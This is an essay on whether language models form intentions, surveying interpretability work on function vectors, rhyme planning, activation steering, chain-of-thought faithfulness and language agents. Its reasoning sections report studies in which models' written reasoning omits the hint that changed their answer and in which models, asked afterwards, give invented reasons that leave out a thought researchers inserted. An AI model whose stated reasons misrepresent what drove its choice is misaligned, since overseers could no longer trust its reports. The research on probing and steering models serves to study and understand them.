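Researchers can read, copy and change every number inside an open language model while it runs, which nobody can do to a brain. Two lines of experiment have found internal states that shape what a model goes on to write. Interviewed on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast about his survey, Williams compares these states with intentions on five properties:

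- **Directive function.** An intention serves to make the world fit its content, not to record how the world is.
- **Distality.** It can come long before the action as well as just before it.
- **Abstraction.** It can leave details open, as an intention to get a well-paid job does.
- **Commitment.** It settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
- **Planning.** It calls for means and restricts what else the person can intend.

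He draws the last two mainly from Bratman and doesn't offer the list as an agreed definition. He doubts that "Is it an intention?" has a clear yes or no answer when a state has only some of the properties.

### A state that sets the task

Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will usually continue with "down", though the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for an internal state that carries the task from the examples to the answer.

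The researchers first averaged the activity in one layer of GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion weights, at the last token of many prompts made up of pairs of opposites. When they added this average to the model's activity as it processed a single new word with no examples, GPT-J gave the right opposite 24.3 per cent of the time. To get a stronger effect, they turned to GPT-J's 448 attention heads, the separate parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another.

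1. They ran the model on prompts with good examples and recorded each head's average output for the task.
2. They ran it on scrambled prompts, with random answers beside the words, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was.
3. During a scrambled run, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

   effect of head = P(correct, with the replacement) − P(correct, without it).

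4. They averaged these effects over tasks and prompts, and picked the ten heads with the largest.

A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs for that task (a vector is a list of numbers). Todd and colleagues added this vector to the activity of a layer about a third of the way through each model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over six tasks, including opposites, French translations and capital cities.

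| Model | Scrambled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The figures cover only questions that the model could already answer after ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

The vector also works in ordinary prose. Given "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of *x* 67.7 per cent of the time with the vector for opposites and 0.3 per cent of the time without it. With the vector for capitals, GPT-J continued a sentence about what comes to mind when you think of the Netherlands with Amsterdam instead of tulips.

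A function vector might seem to be no more than a push towards likely answers. To check, Todd and colleagues built a substitute that favoured the same 100 words as the vector for opposites. It scored 4.8 per cent, against 48.2 per cent for the original. The vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they start a procedure for later layers to carry out. Some can even be combined by arithmetic:

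last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy.

Here "last copy" means repeating the last item in a list, and "first capital" means giving the capital of the first country. GPT-J named the last country's capital 60 per cent of the time with the combined vector, but only 32 per cent with ten examples. The same arithmetic for French translation worked only 6 per cent of the time.

If a function vector is an intention, it is a counterexample to reading (a), because it forms without the model writing out any steps. It doesn't help decide whether reading (b) is true, because these experiments didn't test for a desire or a belief behind it.

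It is less clear that a model maintains such a state. In the prose tests, the experimenters added the vector again for every new token, so they caused any persistence. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied task states that work when someone moves them into another run of the model. These states came and went sporadically during a prompt, unlike a more inert kind of task representation. Ana's intention could also come and go as brain activity, as long as something brought it back when she needed it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method from examples to instructions, which are closer to how people usually give an agent its goals.

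### A rhyme word present before its line begins

The other line of experiment concerns one particular word, whereas a function vector concerns a kind of task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet that opened with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

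A model could produce this line by improvising word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, and Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that it did. Because each unit in the model helps to carry many contents, they first trained a second network to approximate the model's calculations using 30 million "features", each of which is rarely active and often has a recognisable meaning. They traced which features contributed to a given word, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model. They found the following:

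1. The end of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it.
2. At the line break, before the second line began, these activated features for candidate endings, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line. They also made "like" more likely on the way there, through features that are active before comparisons.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. They also injected a feature for "green" taken from another poem, which made "green" a likely ending, but only if they injected it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. One of these poems opened with moonlight, and without the injection the model's second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the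 meadow's verdant green".

So changing one inner state alters both the line's last word and the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes.

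The model wrote a sensible line leading to "green", which spoiled the couplet because it doesn't rhyme with "light". A poet who intended to rhyme would drop "green" on noticing the clash. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers forced the "green" state on the model. Still, the state had its effects whether or not it suited the poem, which Bratman's consistency demand would rule out in a planner.

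The undisturbed couplet fits reading (c), since "rabbit" is a sensible ending for a writer who wants a rhyme and has mentioned a carrot in the first line. It may also fit reading (b), if the rhyme features act as a desire for a rhyme and their links to "rabbit" and "habit" act as a belief about which words rhyme. But the rhyme features might only record how the first line sounded. A defender of reading (a) could call the whole chain tacit reasoning, though the model writes none of it down.

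### The same experiment in other models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for similar planning in 23 publicly downloadable models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a method called steering that takes less computation. To change a couplet's rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they took the model's average activity at one token of first lines ending in "-ight" and subtracted the average for first lines ending in "-ing". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity at that token of a new poem. In one example, steering changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

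To test whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word and had the model complete what was left. Every model supplied a word with the missing rhyme more often than chance. When the lines had been steered toward a new rhyme, the models supplied that rhyme about as often as they had supplied the original one. Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, for example from "eye" to "heart", which changed how often the model wrote "an" or "a" before the noun. They conclude that such planning is universal in language models, though weaker in small ones.

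The rhyming result depends on where the researchers steered the models. All the models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only two, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, responded strongly to steering at the line break. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so steering at that word may simply cause the model to process "wing" as if it were "light". That would give the model a false record of the first line, not a new goal for the second.

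Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more directly whether models use a plan for the rhyme at the line break. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activity there, and the predictions improved as models got larger. They then copied activity at the line break from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched the rhyme 63 per cent of the time at the most effective layer, although with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could be anywhere from about 48 to 78 per cent. It had almost no effect in any of the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which kept drawing on the original rhyme word throughout the line. The probe results alone would have wrongly suggested that several of these models were using a plan at the line break.

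*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if one representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words chosen to fit it. Some models do this in simple cases. For example, a representation of "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing it changes what they write. When writing couplets, the models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

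Smaller models seem to plan even less. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) injected the word "around" into a small Gemma model at each token of an unfinished verse. The word's probability rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent when it was injected at the last token of the prompt, and hardly changed when it was injected anywhere else. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's planning site, but corrected the claim in July 2026 after further experiments showed that the line break has no causal effect in the models he tested. His prompts also stop just before the rhyme, so the state that affects the rhyming word comes only one step ahead of it.

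The evidence for a plan that forms at the line break and guides a whole line comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Gemma models. Several of these studies found more planning in larger models, so newer models may plan further ahead.

### Does the state direct the text or describe it?

Steering the last word of a line raises a more general problem, because a state can affect behaviour by describing something. Ana's belief that the 14 stops at the hospital affects where she goes, but it isn't an intention. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, notes that philosophers have mostly written about descriptive content, or what a state represents the world as being like, although neuroscientists also attribute content to states such as motor commands. The challenge in the title comes from William Ramsey, one of the philosophers behind Network A, who asked what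 a state must do in a system to count as a representation.

Function vectors do well on Ward's standard, which is reaching the same outcome under varying conditions. The vector for opposites produces opposites after a bare word, after scrambled examples and in the middle of several different sentences. The injected "green" also does fairly well, since it made lines on quite different subjects end the same way.

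Williams accepts this as evidence of a directive function but sees two complications. The first is that a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. Suppose a user pastes in a complete poem, and a "rabbit" state forms at the first line break. The second line is already in the prompt, so the state can't be directing it and at most predicts how it will end. If the prompt had stopped at the line break, the same state could have directed the model's continuation.

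Williams's other complication is that, on some theories, a thing's function is what it was selected for, as hearts were selected for pumping blood. During basic training, a model only predicts the next token of texts that people wrote. A state that helped it do so was selected for predicting, even if it later proves useful for steering what the model writes. Further training on a model's own answers could select states for what they make the model write. Williams therefore thinks that some models may have states with a directive function in this historical sense, while others have states that only play the causal role. Functionalists who define an intention by its present role can ignore this difference, but they still have to deal with the timing.

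Anscombe's contrast between the shopper's list and the detective's suggests an experiment. Once the "rabbit" state has formed, an experimenter could replace one of the model's words with another that leads more naturally to "habit". The state should fade if it is a prediction, but if it works like an intention, it should survive and the next few words should bring the line back towards "rabbit". The rhyming studies mostly did the reverse, changing the state and looking at the effect on the text.

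### Williams's verdicts

| Property | Verdict on the two candidates |
|---|---|
| Directive function | Some evidence for both, with the complications above |
| Distality | A fairly strong case for both, but unclear how far ahead |
| Abstraction | A fairly strong case for both, but unclear how abstract |
| Planning | A fairly strong case, mainly from the rhyming study |
| Commitment | The weakest point for both |

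These internal states influence words only a short distance ahead by human standards. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of its line, whereas Ana's intention had to last all afternoon. It is easier to accept that the states are abstract, because the vector for opposites works for any word that has an opposite, and the states that Maar and colleagues steered specify a rhyme but not a particular word.

On planning, Williams points out that the rhyme features activate several words that would complete the rhyme, much as an end requires means, and that "rabbit" then influences the words leading up to it. Todd and colleagues weren't studying how one task state affects another, so their work provides little evidence about planning.

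Williams is more positive in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, written with several colleagues. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, philosophers have proposed three kinds of intention as necessary for authoring an artwork, and there is evidence that all three may arise in at least some generative models. This is compatible with the verdicts above if an artist's intentions don't need every property on Williams's list.

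### Why commitment fares worst

At the line break, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are active at the same time. Williams says all of them seem to influence both the words in between and the ending. That makes the candidate endings look more like Ana's competing desires for the evening than her intention to take the 14.

He illustrates the point with ten imaginary runs, of which seven end in "rabbit" and others in "habit" or "grab it". The seven is unrelated to the 70 per cent in the injection experiment. This part of his case doesn't depend on whether a random draw can count as a choice, which is a separate dispute. In the main rhyming example, Lindsey and colleagues removed the randomness by having the model take the most likely token at every step, and the "habit" features were still active.

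In Tekülve and Schöner's painting robot, competing units inhibit one another until only one remains active. Anthropic's account of the couplet describes nothing like this. Williams suspects the difference is fundamental, because language models always have many features active at once, and leaning towards a good ending is enough for their tasks. He allows that researchers may still find some other state that settles the matter.

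Friedman and Duede replied that committed people often keep a Plan B. The suppression experiment fits their reply quite well, since "habit" took over when the researchers removed "rabbit", as a reserve plan would. Researchers could test whether "habit" was only a reserve by suppressing it and leaving "rabbit" alone. An unchanged line would mean that it was only a reserve, while a change in wording would mean that both candidates had been shaping the line together, as Williams thinks.

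Commitment might also build up as the line gets longer. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", it is very unlikely to end the line with "habit". Maar and colleagues' completion test suggests this too, because the words of the second line often led to the right rhyme even after they had deleted the first. In that case, part of what keeps the model on course is the text already written, not an inner state. Similarly, Ana is less likely to go home once the bus is moving, though not because she has become more resolute.

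Jacopin also uses the word "commitment", but more narrowly. In the small models he studied, an early layer fixes an answer and no later layer reverses it, even when the answer is wrong. Commitment in Bratman's sense resists reconsideration only when there is no good reason to reconsider, so a process that can't correct its mistakes lacks that kind of stability.

Tool use may be a better place to look, because an agent that sends an email has taken one action rather than another. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* describes tests on 12 models that choose from a list of tools. Adding the difference between the models' average internal activity for two tools switched their choice from one to the other 77 to 100 per cent of the time, and the details they then filled in had the right format for the new tool. This is good evidence of a state that directs the next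 action. But the prompts had only one turn, so the models had no occasion to keep to a choice or reconsider it.

### Does anything inside a model work like a desire?

Reading (b) requires a desire and a belief that cause the intention. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for something like the desire in Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. An earlier report on the Gemma experiments, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, calls the target an "evaluative representation", roughly an internal state that encodes how much the model wants something and helps cause its choice.

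The researchers gave the models pairs of tasks and recorded which one they chose. They trained a linear probe to predict these choices from the models' internal activity. The probe multiplies each number in the activity by a fixed weight and adds the results to give each task a score. If the probe works, the model tends to choose the task with the higher score.

A probe could predict a model's choices just by learning which topics are popular with it. If a model usually prefers maths to letter-writing, a probe that only detected maths would get many of its choices right. To test for this, Gilg and colleagues changed the models' preferences, with instructions or by giving them different personas. They report that the vector they found tracks the preferences as these shift, which a detector of maths would not do.

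They also steered Gemma 3 27B along this vector to see whether the state influences choices or only accompanies them. The earlier report describes the effect as "weak but statistically significant". The state therefore seems to have some influence, but other factors may determine much of the choice. The effect may also be weak because the probe matches the real cause only roughly.

The personas make the result harder to interpret. A novelist can keep track of what a villain wants without wanting it herself, and a model's preference state might likewise only describe the character it is playing. But a novelist has other aims that determine what she does with the villain's wishes. If the character's preferences themselves determine which task the model takes on, it is less clear that the state is only a description of the character.

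Even if the state is a desire, reading (b) also requires a belief about means, and choosing between two offered tasks hardly requires one. The test for the journey-planning network would also work here. An experimenter could tell the model that finishing a task it usually avoids will unlock one it usually prefers, then remove that link, and see whether the model's choices change each time. Researchers could also look for a state that continues to represent the preferred task while the model works on the other.

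## Whether written reasoning forms a model's intention or follows it

The rhyme states and function vectors form without written reasons, but many current models write out reasons before they answer a question or use a tool. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. A model asked to get Ana to the hospital might write that visiting ends at eight, that the 14 gets there by six and that it should therefore book the 14, and then book it. Anyone can read these steps, so the model seems to meet even reading (a), which requires an episode of explicit reasoning.

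Reading (a) also requires the intention to come *from* that episode. The model might have settled on the 14 while processing the request, and then produced the kind of passage that usually comes before a booking. The text could still affect what the model books, since it becomes part of the model's input. Researchers have studied how much the text matters by checking what it leaves out, trying to predict the choice before the text begins, and altering the text.

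### What the reasoning leaves out

In the simplest test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. If the hint makes the model switch to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent for 12 open models on the same test. These figures depend partly on how the replies are classified, since three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same replies.

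Written reasoning can also mislead when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". It also describes cases where the reasoning states no false cause, but nobody could have used it to predict what the model did next.

These results show that the written reasoning is incomplete, not that it has no effect. Ana could leave her dislike of driving out of her reasoning and still take the 14 because of what she read in the timetable.

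### Predicting the choice before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded their internal activity just before they began to reason. They built a probe from the difference between the average activity before a "yes" answer and before a "no" answer. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.988 and 1.000 on questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, but between 0.688 and 0.878 on logical deduction. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, for example from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent in Gemma 2 9B.

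Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' activity towards the opposite answer as they wrote. This often changed the answer, and the reasoning changed to suit it. One model had correctly judged a sentence about sport but now supported the wrong answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the stated premises stayed true but the new answer didn't follow from them, so the model hadn't inferred the answer from those premises.

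Using a tool is closer to acting on an intention than answering a quiz. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool, and the probes scored above 0.9 before the first word of reasoning. Steering the models changed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play the song. When steered towards using a tool, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

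This is good evidence that something relevant to the decision exists before the text, but it may not be a decision. Whether a model should call a tool depends largely on whether a suitable tool is available, so the probe may have detected the model's assessment that one fits. Steering that assessment could explain the volume example, since a model that mistook the volume control for a play button would have a reason to press it. The early state would then be more like a belief than an intention. In both studies, the researchers also kept steering while the model wrote, so they may have changed the decision by changing the reasoning.

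### Leaning towards an answer and settling on it

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer at once, a method that doesn't need a probe. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of cases, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When the task was to pick one tool from a list, the choice almost never changed.

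"Decide" may be too strong a word for this. If a colleague had made Ana answer immediately at noon, she might have said "the bus" while still seriously considering a telephone call, like Bratman's undecided library-goer. A forced answer shows what the model would do if it had to act now, but not whether it has settled the question.

Finding that out requires giving the model some reason to change. Cox and colleagues did something close to this when they replaced a model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, all five models changed their answers more than half the time, although the probe could predict their usual answers almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that the models had no intentions, since an intention can also change in response to what looks like a good reason. But a state that one bad argument overturns so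 often is easier to describe as a leaning than as an intention.

Training also affects when a decision forms. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must choose when to speak. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, this fell to 23.2 per cent, but the model missed 57.9 per cent of the moments when it should have spoken. When the model reasoned in writing, its decision became readable from its internal activity only as it wrote. In a version they trained to decide directly, the decision was readable before the model wrote any text. The same choice can therefore form with or without the help of written text, depending on the version of the model.

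### Harder tasks

Several studies found that the written reasoning matters more when the task is hard for the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a second model that read only the reasoning written so far. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer well before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. Larger models reached their MMLU answers earlier, presumably because they had learned more of them in training.

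In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put a mistake into one step of Gemma 2 9B's reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

| Task | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answer after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

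The type of mistake does not seem to explain the pattern, although the mathematics mistakes were wrong numbers or operations and the others were mostly wrong claims. When Jia and Mu planted wrong numbers in the harder arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5 per cent of the answers were wrong.

A model that gets past a mistake planted in its reasoning may not have ignored that reasoning. Sometimes it notes that the problem gives 3, not 7, and corrects the step. It is hard to tell how often this happens. When Jia and Mu had another model judge the runs that didn't end in a wrong answer, the share it counted as silently ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent, depending on the judge's instructions.

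On some puzzles, models seem to have no answer until they have reasoned in writing. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Llama-3.1-8B puzzles with several candidate answers. The model did no better than chance when it had to answer at once, but was right 51.1 per cent of the time after reasoning in writing. A probe for Qwen3.5-4B's final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but was right 85.7 per cent of the time one token before.

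Han and colleagues also warn that a probe used halfway through a chain of thought may be detecting only the next name the model will mention. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, however, the final answer was much easier to identify than the next name, and they couldn't establish why. The warning applies less to probes used before the reasoning starts, because the next word at that point is rarely an answer.

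Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which the answer settles. They kept only cases in which reasoning had made the model much more confident of its final answer, then forced an answer after each sentence. Usually one sentence produced most of the increase in confidence. Gemma 4 26B reached that sentence after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers up to that point, and in 95 per cent when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which resampled the reasoning from the start of each sentence, similarly reports that a few sentences, which it calls thought anchors, guide the rest.

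Before the settling point, gpt-oss-20b often tried other answers. Afterwards it kept the same answer, even while writing apparent doubts and checks. This is more like commitment in Bratman's sense than anything in the rhyming experiments, where "rabbit" and "habit" both stayed active. But it is unclear whether the model would have changed its answer, as a reasonable planner would, if one of those checks had found a real mistake.

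*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that text can produce a choice. The researchers asked three models for lists. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, for example, the models included Einstein more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then inserted a thought at the start of the model's reasoning, such as that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Across 50 such requests, the expected item appeared only 7 to 44 per cent of the time. Because the researchers wrote the inserted thought, it can't have been a record of a decision the model had already made.

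### A model agent on a grid

In most of these experiments, the model gives a single answer. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B on a task that required many moves. They gave it a complete map of a grid with walls and a goal square, which it had to reach. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model reasoned in writing and then moved one square at a time.

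When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from texts about games that keys are worth having.

They trained probes on the agent's activity before and after it reasoned:

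| What the probe had to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| The next move (guessing: 25%) | 41.5% | 66.5% |

For sequences of five moves or more, activity before the reasoning gave better predictions than activity after it. Even so, the probe got all five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The agent seems to start with a rough route and an imprecise map, and to have a clearer next move by the time it finishes writing. On this reading, a vague distal plan would come before the text, and a proximal intention would form during it.

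The decoded maps also help to explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. An agent that moves efficiently towards where it takes the goal to be acts much as reading (b) describes, with an end and a mistaken belief about how to reach it.

The evidence is weakest on causation. When the researchers altered the agent's internal activity directly, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Altering a single layer at the positions where their probes worked had no effect. The probes may be detecting traces of the map and the plan rather than the states that the agent uses to choose its moves.

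### Steps that a model could state but doesn't write

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for states that a model can report and that also guide its reasoning. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that a person becomes conscious of something when her brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech and planning. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), takes no position on whether models have experiences. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in internal activity affects the chance that the model will produce that token, now or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. The average identifies states that make a model ready to produce a word, whether or not it does.

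Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, describe the main experiments in the invited *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When the researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared among these states, though the model wrote neither. In another experiment, a model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped its state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named French as the passage's language and the franc as the country's old currency. It still continued the passage in Spanish, so this automatic skill didn't depend on the swapped state. When the researchers suppressed most of the reportable states, the model remained fluent but did badly on tasks that needed flexible reasoning.

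This complicates the contrast between Ana's two mornings. Explicit reasoning needs only steps that the reasoner *could* state, and 9 followed by 7 seems to qualify. A parallel network may therefore reason explicitly without writing anything down. A defender of reading (a) could accept this, and might prefer it to a chain of thought that leaves things out. She would still need to show that the network uses such steps to make decisions as well as to do arithmetic.

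In an experiment that comes close to testing this, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct then improved even when nobody interrupted. Internal states representing words such as "honest" had appeared among those the model could report, and removing them largely undid the improvement, so what the model was ready to say about its conduct had come to help guide that conduct.

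Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels with the human workspace, but also differences that matter for intention. In people, a content enters the workspace either fully or not at all. Later analyses by Gurnee and colleagues found that something similar happens when a model is given ambiguous evidence, as its later layers quickly settle on one reading. As with the people who watched moving dots, settling what the evidence shows isn't yet settling what to do. The model also largely lacks the feedback loops that keep a content active in the brain, and it has no lasting memory of past episodes. An agent built on such a model needs another way to keep a plan from lunch until half past five, and engineers usually have it write the plan down.

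### Plans stored as sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use the term "language agent" for a language model inside a larger program with files that record the agent's observations, beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. Their main example comes from Park and colleagues, who put 25 such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent's program saves what the agent observes, uses the language model to pick out important memories and draw general conclusions from them, and then has the model write a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, then invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

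Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents have beliefs and desires on most leading theories. The demanding case is representationalism, for which they use three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor:

1. The states must have contents that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. Sentences do.
2. The states must have causal powers. Which sentences are in the file affects what the agent does.
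3. Common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of the states. People can predict the party-giver's behaviour from what it wants and what it has observed.

They conclude that the agents' "language of thought is English". Their argument is about beliefs and desires, but the stored plan is an even better candidate for an intention. It lasts all day, raises questions about how to carry it out, and stays open to revision. It also seems to satisfy reading (a), since the model writes it after receiving the stored beliefs and desires as input.

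One objection is that a sentence in a file affects the agent only when the language model processes it, and that model is the same parallel network whose intentions are in doubt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the sentences depend on the model, since they say the sentences get their roles from how the program has the model process them. The objection shows that the sentences aren't intentions on their own, just as a note in Ana's diary wouldn't be one if she had forgotten how to read, but the whole agent could still have intentions. Something has to apply a sentence without consulting a further sentence about how to apply it, or the agent would face the same kind of regress as a person who had to deliberate before every deliberation.

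The objection is stronger if the network doesn't act on the sentences it writes. It might write a plan because plans usually appear at that point, then act from habits that no file records, as the grid agent did when it went after useless keys. Engineers can check this by editing the files. Suppose an agent's files contain a desire to see Ana's brother and a plan to take the 14 at half past five. If the engineers change the plan to taking the train, and the agent goes to the station, turns down a lift and looks up platforms, the written plan is helping to fill the role of an intention.

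That wouldn't show where the plan came from. To test its origin, the engineers would have to change the stored desire *before* the agent plans. If the agent still planned a trip to the hospital, the stored desire hadn't produced the plan, whatever reasons the agent wrote beside it. A stored plan could therefore pass the test for what an intention does without having formed in the way reading (a) requires.

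### People who invent reasons

People also give reasons that had no part in their choices. Dehaene and Naccache mention choice blindness, which Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the switch and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, a kind of sincere invention that psychologists call confabulation.

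Models do something similar when questioned afterwards. Hao and colleagues asked their models why they had left Einstein out. The models acknowledged the inserted thought in 14.2 to 70.9 per cent of cases when it was plausible, but in only 1.0 to 17.9 per cent when it was an outburst about hating humans. They mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Yet the inserted thought had changed the list, so a model's later explanation can be false even when its earlier reasoning affected what it did.

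Choice blindness therefore resembles these later explanations more than it resembles a chain of thought, which comes before the answer. It also counts against treating invented reasons as proof that a system has no intentions, since the people in Johansson's experiment really had chosen a face, even if they couldn't say why. A model that settles on a tool and then writes its reasons fails reading (a) on that occasion, as does a person who makes up her mind and then looks for an argument.

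## Whether sampling from probabilities can count as choosing

When a language model books the 14 for Ana, the last step is usually a random draw, so the same model might have booked the train on another run. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that such a draw is not a choice, and that a system that works this way can't be answerable for what it produces.

### From responsibility to ownership

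Keshet's argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this sort is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models, and similar systems that sample from a learned distribution, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
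5. So they aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Step 1 relies on the contrast between deliberately deceiving someone and hurting someone during an epileptic seizure. People blame a man only for the deceit, because it expresses a course of action he has committed himself to.

In step 2, "intentionality" has its philosophical sense of being about something, and beliefs have it as much as intentions do. Someone who sees a dog in the yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken. Step 2 also requires ownership, as when a person who has made a promise can later recognise that she kept or broke it,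 and can stand by it or repudiate it.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. Keshet points out that models learn statistical relations among tokens, which, by John Searle's and Stevan Harnad's arguments, can't give the tokens any meaning for the system itself. The output then comes from a probability distribution, and nothing endorses it. Keshet thinks written reasoning doesn't help, because a system that generates several explanations and keeps the most frequent one is counting them rather than weighing them as reasons.

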